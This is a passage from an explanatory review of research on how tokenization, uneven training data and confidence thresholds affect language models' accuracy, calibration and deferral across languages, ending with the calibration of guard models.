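| Uyghur | Arabic and Latin | Latin 0.3 points higher | 0.90 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if script had no effect. Only the Kazakh result falls below the usual limit of 0.05, and it would no longer do so after a standard correction for running four tests.

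Nine of the 11 models scored higher on the Kazakh questions when they were written in Cyrillic, by an average of nearly 12 points. The results for the two exceptions, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 9B, are doubtful. They got 14% and 11% of the Cyrillic questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The marking program counted more than 60% of Gemma's answers to those questions as wrong because it couldn't read them.

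Galyukshev and Alimova suggest that Russian helps, because models trained on a lot of Russian have learned useful Cyrillic tokens. Similarly, they found that among five Turkic languages written in Latin letters, every model tended to be more accurate in those that shared more tokens with Turkish. But the languages that shared more tokens are also more closely related to Turkish, so the benefit may come from similar words and grammar.

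Script pairs can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because changing the script also changes the amount of relevant training text. Kazakh speakers mostly write in Cyrillic, so Latin Kazakh is rare in training text, and it is also split differently. Either explanation would therefore lead us to expect better results in Cyrillic. Uyghur is more puzzling because its usual script is Arabic, yet Arabic had no advantage on average. Perhaps the models were trained on more Uyghur in Arabic script but had better tokens for Latin letters, and the two effects cancelled out.

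Comparing the same text in two scripts would be most informative if the script that is rarer in the training data needed fewer tokens, because the two explanations would then predict opposite results. Some of the South Asian texts that Arimbur and colleagues compared might meet this condition, since the versions in Latin letters needed far fewer tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer.

### Predicting accuracy from token lengths and entropy

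Galyukshev and Alimova also looked for measurements that could predict a model's accuracy in a language without using labeled answers in that language. They fitted a formula to 13 of the 14 language–script combinations, predicted accuracy in the one left out, and repeated this for each combination.

| Information used | Variance in accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| Fertility | 9% |
| Variation in entropy between questions | 23% |
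| The model's average accuracy in the other 13 | 44% |
| Accuracy in English and Russian, plus the token-length ratio | 73% |
| The same, plus variation in entropy | 75% |

The token-length ratio is the standard deviation of token length, in characters, divided by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. A language with a standard deviation of 3 characters and a fertility of 1.5 would have a ratio of 2, while a more fragmented language with a standard deviation of 1 and a fertility of 4 would have a ratio of 0.25. A high ratio means the vocabulary has some long tokens for the language and needs few tokens per word.

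A vocabulary usually has long Kazakh tokens only if the tokenizer's training text contained plenty of Kazakh, so the ratio may work well because it indicates how much Kazakh text the developers had. Its good result therefore may not support the tokenization explanation, which fertility's poor result might seem to count against.

The paper's explanation is that models process an unfamiliar language inconsistently, with uneven token lengths and entropy that varies a lot between questions. The entropy results fit this, since accuracy correlated more strongly with the variation in entropy (−0.54) than with its mean (−0.49). Variation was the better predictor in all five model families, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemma 3. The token lengths don't fit, because accuracy was higher where they varied more (a correlation of +0.55). This makes sense, since text cut into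 single letters has tokens of very uniform length.

The negative correlation between accuracy and mean entropy is mildly reassuring for safeguards. If near-certain word fragments dominated the average, entropy should have been lower in the languages where the models did badly. However, the correlation mixes differences between languages with differences between models, so weak models with high entropy could have produced it. Galyukshev and Alimova also measured entropy on short written answers and accuracy on separate multiple-choice answers, so their results don't show whether entropy can identify an individual wrong answer.

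### The same text, split differently

Another test keeps the model and the text the same but changes the tokenization. Researchers replace the standard tokens with others that the model's vocabulary allows, such as "t" and "ime" for "time". Zheng, Liu and Ahia did this in English in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) and found that models tuned to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with randomly chosen tokenizations and up to 90.8% with text split into single characters.

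Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They split the whole prompt at random, with every valid tokenization equally likely. The losses below are percentages of each model's normal accuracy.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
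|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Losses tended to be larger in languages that the tokenizer already fragmented more. Llama and Qwen3 lost most on school mathematics, and Gemma lost most on reading comprehension. Both tasks required a written answer, unlike the four multiple-choice tests.

Longer inputs can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than normal. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. It fell by about 3 points on average across 24 languages, whereas all three models lost more than 6 points on this test with unrestricted random splits. Length didn't necessarily cause the rest of the drop, because a tokenization of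 nearly normal length probably also leaves most words split as usual.

Ghosh and Jyothi left the nine most fragmented languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of their main results because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. An average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen3's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. They reported science results separately for seven of the nine languages, with the averages below.

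| Model | Normal splits | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9% | 46.3% | 40.9% |

Qwen3 looks robust here because its tokenizer already splits this text almost into single characters. Gemma is normally more accurate, but when its text was split into characters, it did worse than Qwen3 does with its normal splits. Qwen3 had trained on such fine splits in these languages, and Gemma hadn't. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that much of the loss comes from the splits being unfamiliar rather than small. Qwen3 always receives Tamil questions in the form it trained on, so the losses from random splitting probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary fragmentation.

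### Training on varied splits

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training a model on many tokenizations of the same text should help. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 on about 1,100 English science questions using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. They tested the fine-tuned model across languages.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, normal splits | Accuracy, random splits | Loss |
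|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 copies of each question, normal splits | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies of each question, varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Ghosh and Jyothi call this an effective remedy, but most of the improvement also appeared with normal splits. Varying the splits added only about 1 point on randomly split text, and the relative loss ended up unchanged.

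*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports much better results for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splitting reduced the model's accuracy on the Language Game test by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on randomly varied splits, the reduction was as small as 0.3%. The Llama model was trained on the same task it was tested on, while Qwen3 had to apply what it learned in English to other languages.

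These re-splitting studies measured model performance, not entropy or calibration. When accuracy falls from 67% to 63%, confidence might fall by the same amount, and a safeguard that defers uncertain cases would then catch many of the extra errors. If confidence stayed the same, the safeguard would miss more errors.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Researchers can also train models that match except for their tokenizers. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison each had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on the same mixture of text in 31 languages. The researchers measured surprise per byte on parallel sentences and compared tokenizers within each language, which avoids the problems of comparing per-byte values across scripts.

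The choice of tokenizer affected every language more than random variation between training runs did. It generally mattered more for languages with a smaller share of the training text (a correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model's predictions worse in all 31 cases, most of all in Chinese. Replacing a tokenizer built from the six largest languages with one built from all 31 improved predictions in 30 of them and didn't make them measurably worse in English. This is strong evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, since the mixture of languages the models learned from didn't change.

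However, giving languages with little text even more of the vocabulary made the model's predictions worse. Meister and colleagues gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least text for training the model. Tamil got the largest share, and the model's surprise per byte on Tamil rose by 0.27 bits, more than on any other language. The rise was about half as large when the model trained on a bigger collection of text without repeating any of it. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn how to use the extra tokens, which would mean that a better vocabulary can't make up for missing text.

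Lesci and colleagues also show mathematically how splitting and training interact. Splitting a string wouldn't affect a perfect model, but a completely untrained one gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a string split in two therefore starts out 32,000 times less probable than one with its own token. This is a penalty of 10.4 nats, of which about 1 nat remained in their largest trained model. A model might keep more of the penalty in a language with little training text, although in their English models the penalty grew slowly during most of training.

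### Fairer vocabularies and byte-level models

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* changes how a tokenizer chooses which pair to merge next. At each step, it finds the language with the worst current compression and merges the most common pair in that language, rather than the most common pair in the whole sample. This reduced inequality in token counts between languages by up to 89%, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

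Models with these vocabularies matched ordinary ones on 12 multilingual benchmarks. If fragmentation were the main reason for poor answers, reducing it this much should have improved them. Speakers of languages with little training data would still benefit from lower costs and from fitting more text into a prompt.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared a byte-level model, which has no learned vocabulary, with 13 otherwise identical models that used popular tokenizers. All had about a billion parameters and were trained on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The researchers then altered simple questions in ways that real users might, for example with typing mistakes or missing spaces.

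The byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy to such noise in English and 18% in the other languages, compared with averages of 15% and 21% for all 14 models. Using bytes therefore reduced the loss outside English but didn't bring it down to the English level, and even a classifier without subword tokens can make unequal errors across languages. Fertility didn't explain which tokenizers did best. TokenMonster, which lost the least accuracy overall, has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English.

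These experiments also show why it is hard to keep training equal. Altıntaş and colleagues followed common practice and trained every model on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Fragmentation can therefore cause a lack of training when the token budget is fixed, because the model learns from less text. When the researchers instead gave four of the models equal amounts of text, accuracy on the unaltered questions changed, but the differences in robustness remained.

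Neither Altıntaş and colleagues nor Meister and colleagues measured calibration. Surprise per byte is related to calibration because it falls both when a model learns more and when its probabilities become better calibrated, but a single figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

### What a single answer letter can show

Much of the evidence for uneven training comes from multiple-choice tests. The answer is a single letter, so token splitting in the answer can't explain poor calibration on these tests, though splitting in the question still could.

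Even a single letter can be tokenized in more than one way. Prompts for these tests often end with "Answer:", and the space before the letter can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these two tokenizations using the same model and text. These are the calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Space separate from the letter | Space joined to the letter |
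|---|---|---|
| English | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| German | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| French | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Hindi | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Chinese | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Joining the space to the letter reduced the gap between Hindi and English from 3.8 points to 1.6 and raised accuracy in every language. This is direct evidence that tokenization can affect calibration unequally across languages, but it concerns a detail of the prompt's format rather than the splitting of Hindi words.

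All these errors are far below the 23% average that Zhou and colleagues found outside English with Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that *Mind the Gap* rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1, while in Zhou and colleagues' results some probability seems to have gone to other tokens. The prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from rescaling.

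Multiple-choice confidence can also be uninformative in any language. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question. The Mistral models were an exception.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would use one model and one set of texts, vary only the splitting, and measure calibration on answers written freely in the user's language. The difficulty is that an ordinary model has practised only its own tokenizer's splits, so any other split also tests how it copes with something unfamiliar. Retraining with a new tokenizer avoids this but produces a different model. A model that had trained on many random tokenizations of every text would avoid both problems. The experiment could run like this:

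1. Train one such model on equal amounts of text in English, Hindi and Amharic, and another on the usual unequal amounts.
2. Give both models open questions with known answers, splitting the same text into long tokens in one condition and short ones in the other.
3. Sample several answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies calibration of this kind, which doesn't depend directly on how many tokens an answer has.
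4. Score the same answers by token entropy and sequence probability, again with long and short tokens.
5. Calculate ECE and AUROC for each score, language and model.

If tokenization distorts only the measurement, splitting text into shorter tokens will change token-based scores but not accuracy or meaning-based confidence. If shorter tokens also make text harder for the model to process, accuracy will fall too, even in the model with equal training. If uneven training is the main cause, the gaps between languages will be large in the model with unequal training and small in the model with equal training, however the text is split.

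Some of the materials already exist. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes comparable tokenizers for 97 languages, built with matching vocabulary sizes and amounts of text. Suitable models are harder to find. Meister and colleagues' models scored close to chance on Belebele, the reading test that Zhou and colleagues used, so their confidence on it would mean little. Altıntaş and colleagues' released models answer more than 70% of the unaltered *TokSuite* questions correctly, but the general-knowledge set has only 40 distinct questions, too few to estimate calibration reliably.

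## Whether one confidence threshold protects all languages equally

Developers have to choose thresholds while the cause of the language gaps is still disputed. The simplest option is to set one threshold using English examples, or examples pooled from many languages, and apply it to everyone. This protects people equally only if answers above the threshold are right about equally often in every language.

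### A threshold chosen in English

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tests this with 25 open "decision models", which are fine-tuned to choose between fixed options and return a probability for each, so that other software can act on those probabilities. The models answered matched questions in English and 13 other languages, on tasks ranging from exam knowledge to recognising harmful requests. For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the other languages.

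| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

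On average, confidence fell only half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, 10% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 5% in English, even though the models accepted slightly fewer answers in Tamil (80%, compared with 85%). The researchers also chose the threshold on half the questions and applied it to the other half. Accepted answers were then right 94.9% of the time in English and 92.5% in the other languages, so the gap doesn't come from fitting the threshold to particular English questions.

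Overconfidence grew more in Swahili than in Tamil, yet the accepted answers were slightly worse in Tamil. One likely reason is that the scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially in Tamil. AUROC was 4.2 points lower in Tamil than on the same questions in English, and 2.6 points lower in Swahili.

Language accounted for 60% of the variation in how much accuracy was lost. The base model, the general model that a developer fine-tunes, accounted for another 34%, mostly because some base models are weak in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base accounted for only 3%. All eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. A developer serving Tamil speakers would therefore learn more from a model's base than from its rank on an English leaderboard.

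Fine-tuning had more influence on overconfidence. Language explained 42% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew, the base model explained 20%, and differences between models with the same base explained 22%.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points in Tamil, but two published decision models built on it lost only 4.6 on average. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so most of the 16.3-point loss could be avoided without changing the tokenizer.

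### Correct answers that wait for a person

A threshold can also fail by holding back good answers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity now offer decision models that return option probabilities, although the leading companies have withdrawn token probabilities from many of their other models. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent each of the three models 1,000 commands for a voice assistant in 51 languages. The model had to identify which of 59 things the user wanted. The system handled the request automatically if the model's top option had a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise deferred it to a person.

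| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests handled automatically | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili requests handled automatically | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Javanese requests handled automatically | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Handled English requests with a wrong answer | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest such error rate in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

OpenAI's model correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer. Among the requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the system handled the English version more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points. The gap therefore can't be due only to less accurate answers in other languages.

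A calibration test could miss this problem, because a model that is less confident in Javanese can still be well calibrated if it is also less accurate. The ECE of OpenAI's model didn't differ detectably from the English figure in any language.

With these commands, the confidence threshold of 0.9 mostly delayed good answers for non-English speakers, whereas in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* the same threshold mostly let wrong answers through. The difference is probably partly due to the task. When Yao and colleagues asked whether one sentence followed from another, the error rate among automatically handled answers reached 29% in Urdu.

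### Test questions that hide part of the gap

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and developers increasingly use language models to translate them. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points on human-translated items and 0.6 points on items the researchers translated with a language model. The two groups covered different tasks and languages, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the translation method caused the gap.

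The researchers therefore gave all 25 models the same questions in both a human translation and a language model's translation. The questions came from the reading test Belebele and from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

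| Test and language | English original | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

Overconfidence also usually shrank with machine translation. On the Vietnamese XNLI items, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 8.2 points when a human translated them and by 2.4 points when a language model did. A developer who tested a threshold on machine-translated questions could easily decide that the threshold was safe.

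The researchers suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, so other models follow it more easily. Some human translations may also contain mistakes that make the questions harder, in which case the true gap lies between the two figures. But real users don't write translated English, and Yao and colleagues also tested requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests that the model got right in both versions, the system handled the English version 25 to 33 points more often.

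### How split conformal prediction sets a threshold

Split conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used it to sort news articles into seven topics in 16 languages spoken in Africa. They allowed a miss rate, α, of 10%. The method works like this:

1. Set aside n articles whose correct topics are known and which the classifier didn't see in training.
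2. For each one, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct topic. A high score means the classifier thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new article, keep every topic with a probability of at least 1 − q. These topics form the prediction set.
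5. If the set contains exactly one topic, assign it automatically. Otherwise, send the article to a person.

With 99 articles set aside, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.6, so a topic qualifies if its probability is at least 0.4. An article with 0.70 for politics and 0.15 for sport gets the label "politics". An article goes to a person if more than one topic qualifies, as with 0.48 for politics and 0.42 for business, or if none does.

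The set is guaranteed to contain the correct topic at least 90% of the time if the new article comes from the same mix as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct topic. The share of sets that contain the correct topic is called the conformal coverage. An automatic label can be wrong only when the set misses the correct topic, so at most 10% of all articles should get a wrong automatic label.

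The coverage guarantee applies to the mix of languages as a whole. When Vangala and Vangala chose one threshold from examples in all the languages together, conformal coverage was 90.2% overall, but only 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili, compared with 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. The classifier often gave the correct topic of a Somali article a low probability, so a threshold suited to easier languages excluded it.

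A separate threshold for each language brought them all to between 89% and 91%, with no retraining. In Somali, the change had a high price:

| Somali news | One pooled threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic labels that are correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| Wrong automatic labels per 1,000 articles | about 186 | about 32 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the method is stricter than necessary. The promise allowed 100 wrong labels per 1,000 articles, but the Somali threshold produced about 32, because many of the sets that left out the correct label belonged to articles that went to a person anyway. A rule that directly limited wrong automatic labels could probably have sent fewer Somali articles to people.

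The classifier used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to calculate topic probabilities from counts of words, pairs of words and character n-grams (strings of two to five neighbouring characters within a word). It wasn't a language model and had no subword tokenizer, so fragmentation can't have caused the disparity in Somali. Fragmentation may still add to such disparities in language models, but removing it wouldn't make a pooled threshold fair.

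Difficulty also depends on the kind of text. With separate thresholds, fewer than 5% of Amharic news articles went to a person. When Vangala and Vangala classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, 85% of the Amharic tweets went to a person.

Some of the tweets were in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were missing from that classifier's training data. With the pooled threshold, the system still labelled 9% of Oromo and 17% of Tigrinya tweets automatically. Those labels were right 34% and 38% of the time, about as often as random guesses among three options would be. Separate thresholds sent at least 95% of these tweets to people, which is safer but leaves almost no labelling automated.

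### Which questions reach the larger model

When a system uses routing instead of deferral, a pooled threshold determines who gets the larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* paired small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with larger ones from the same family (3 to 4 billion) and tested them in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, pooled the questions from all four languages, and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

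They repeated this for three model families and three tasks. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares of questions sent to the larger model ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points, and was largest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension. English speakers usually got the least access to the larger model, with 44% of their questions sent to it on average, compared with 51–53% in the other languages.

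An obvious remedy is an equal quota, which sends on the least confident half of the questions in each language. The table shows results averaged over the nine combinations of task and model family.

| Language | Sent on, pooled ranking | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
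| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Equal quotas made access equal but slightly widened the gap in accuracy. English gained 1.4 points and the other languages lost up to 0.6, so English's lead over Urdu grew from 13 points to 15. English speakers got by far the most accurate answers even under pooled ranking, so the paper's conclusion that pooled ranking most clearly disadvantages English is true of access to the larger model but not of accuracy. If equal accuracy is the aim, the other languages may need more than an equal share of access to the larger model.

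To be useful for routing, low confidence must also identify errors that the larger model would correct. The researchers measured this with AUROC, counting a question as positive if the small model got it wrong and the large one got it right. The average was 71% for sorting texts by topic, 61% for reading comprehension and 51%, barely above chance, for knowledge and reasoning questions.

On the knowledge questions, 63–86% of the small models' answers were wrong even among the fifth with the highest confidence. Routing based on which errors the larger model would fix would have reached 33–36% accuracy, compared with 20–25% for routing based on confidence. These models are very small by current standards, and confidence may be a better guide to correctness in larger ones.

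### What a few hundred labelled examples can repair

The simplest repair is to choose a separate threshold for each language from questions with known answers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* again aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted answers:

| Source of the threshold | Accepted answers right, 13-language average | Accepted answers right, Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | 92.5% | 89.9% |
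| 50 questions in the language | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 200 questions in the language | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| 500 questions in the language | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The case for recalibration is strong. Using 200 labelled questions per language removed most of the excess errors, even in Tamil, and many organisations could collect that many. Vangala and Vangala likewise recommend 100 to 200 examples per language. With only 20 examples, conformal coverage was right on average, but its standard deviation across random samples was 6 points, compared with about 2 points with 200 examples.

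The other common fix is temperature scaling, which could let one threshold work for every language if the temperature is chosen on data from the language it will be used on. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, average confidence outside English was 2.7 points above accuracy before any correction. A temperature chosen on English questions overcorrected, leaving confidence 2.1 points below accuracy. When each language's temperature was chosen on 500 questions in that language, confidence matched accuracy almost exactly on average.

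Temperature scaling makes calibration worse for some models. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, a temperature fitted to English questions raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.8% to 13.6%, and temperatures fitted to 500 questions in each language still left it at 8.9%. A developer should therefore check calibration on questions that weren't used to choose the temperature.

A threshold can also meet its error target on average but miss it in a particular deployment. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds for a 5% error rate on half of their requests and tested them on the other half. In each language, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time. This is expected because, when a threshold is fitted to exactly 5%, chance will put the error rate on new requests above or below that.

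They also tried a statistical test that accepts a threshold only if there is at least 90% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, a threshold passed in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. With 500 requests, the figures were 87%, 78% and 18%. When no threshold passes, every request goes to a person.

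Even a perfectly chosen threshold can't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If many wrong answers have high confidence, the developer has to reject a lot of right answers to get rid of them. These approximate figures for 1,000 questions come from multiplying the average results in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*:

| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, own threshold |
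|---|---|---|---|
| Answered automatically | 850 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong among these | 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Deferred | 150 | 200 | 400 |

The Tamil threshold withholds 50 more wrong answers than the English one, but also 150 more right ones. The share of answers let through falls to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

Grimbly found a much more extreme case with exam questions in 16 African languages. The seven models could answer only 7.6% of the questions if their error rate had to be no higher than in English. They were half as accurate as in English, so even a perfect ranking of their answers by confidence would have allowed only about 51%. Poor ranking accounted for the drop from 51% to 7.6%. Recalibrating each language separately cut ECE from 43% to about 5% but left the share of questions they could answer unchanged, because it didn't change the ranking.

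Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise the language first. Vangala and Vangala note that language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages. Short or mixed-language messages are likely to be especially difficult, such as the Swahili version of the question about the time, "hey siri saa ngapi", which is half in English.

The labelled examples must also resemble what users will write. When Vangala and Vangala set their thresholds on the official development set of tweets and applied them to the test set, conformal coverage in Moroccan Arabic was 80% instead of 90%. The problem disappeared when they mixed the two sets and split them at random. A threshold fitted to last year's messages could fail in the same way.

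Translating each request into English avoids the need for separate thresholds. Yao and colleagues did this with a small OpenAI model. At a cut-off of 0.9, it reduced the average handling gap between English and the other languages from 9–12 points to about 1, among requests answered correctly in both. For OpenAI's decision model, coverage of Swahili requests rose from 36% to 58%, almost the English level, while the error rate among them rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. But when each language had a threshold fitted to the same 5% error rate, English still had 7 to 14 points more coverage. Alfarano and colleagues used a related remedy that needs no separate translator, which was to tell a model to reason in English.

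### Equal errors, equal coverage and equal benefit

A threshold could treat languages equally in several senses. Equal error rates means that automatic answers are wrong equally often in each language. Equal coverage means that the system answers the same share of questions automatically in each language. Equal benefit means that speakers of each language are equally well served, after accounting for mistakes, delays and help from reviewers.

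In the Tamil example, no threshold achieves both aims, because the model is less accurate in Tamil and its confidence is less informative. To match the English error rate, the system has to defer 400 questions per 1,000 instead of 150. To match English coverage, it would have to accept less certain answers than the English threshold allows, and that threshold already results in twice the English error rate.

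A threshold can also look fair because it covers a similar share of questions in each language, yet still let through many wrong answers. Yao and colleagues tested laya-multilingual, a small open model, on judging whether one sentence followed from another. With a threshold of 0.9, the model answered between 71% and 83% of the questions in every language, but its error rate on those questions was as high as 34%.

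Whether equal error rates bring equal benefit depends on what happens to the deferred questions. Suppose a health service has enough reviewers for 150 questions per 1,000 in each language. They can answer every deferred English question but must leave 250 of the 400 deferred Tamil questions unanswered. For a patient with an urgent question, no answer may be worse than one that is right 90% of the time. With enough Tamil-speaking reviewers, deferral could give Tamil speakers better answers than the model would.

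Equal conformal coverage has similar limits. *Beyond Procedure* (2026), a study of fairness in conformal prediction, points out that prediction sets can contain the truth equally often for two groups but be much larger, and so less useful, for one of them. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own conformal threshold, every language reached the 90% target on average with OpenAI's model. But the share of requests whose prediction set contained a single answer was then 51 percentage points higher in English than in the worst-served language, up from 30. Some of this increase came from the model rounding probabilities to two decimal places.

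*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested how conformal prediction sets affect people who use them to make decisions. It recommends giving groups sets of equal size, or an equal share of sets with one option, because those measures matched people's results much better than conformal coverage did. This advice makes sense when a person sees the options and makes the final choice, but it is riskier when software acts on every single-option set. The software would then answer the same share of questions in every language and make more errors in the harder ones.

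The conflict mostly goes away if the model is equally accurate in every language to begin with. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding uncertain answers can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, but that it can work well when the model starts out equally accurate across groups. For Tamil, choosing a base model that loses 4 points of accuracy instead of 15 would probably help more than any adjustment to the threshold.

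### Guard models and their confidence

Guard models also depend on thresholds. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets, calculating confidence from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe", or similar pairs. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging answers, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified.

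WildGuard's ECE for prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets, so a threshold that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another even within a single language. Good classification also didn't guarantee reliable confidence. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% for detecting harmful requests (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but its ECE was 34.9%.

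More recent guard models can have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard and reports that its average ECE, 8.75%, was the lowest of the models compared. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models tested, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also counts how often a model is wrong with more than 90% confidence. These errors may matter more than the average ECE because a filter with a high threshold acts only on high-confidence verdicts.

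Recalibration gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues chose a temperature for each guard model on one dataset and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE for judging answers in eight of the nine models but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard model a blank input, measures how strongly the model favours "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects later verdicts for that bias. For Llama-Guard2, it reduced the error on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised the error on answers from 23.2% to 30.2%.

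A blank input has no language, so a correction based on it is the same for English and Tamil and can't remove a bias that affects only Tamil. Guard models can also react to superficial features of a text. Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 18.2% chance. An unfamiliar script might have a similar effect.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* compared languages, which Liu and colleagues did not, using decision models that classified harmful requests and toxic text. Across the 13 languages, accuracy on these safety tasks fell by 4.3 points compared with English, while confidence fell by only 1.3. In Swahili, the worst case, accuracy fell by 15 points and overconfidence grew by 11.6 points, the largest increase for any task category and language.

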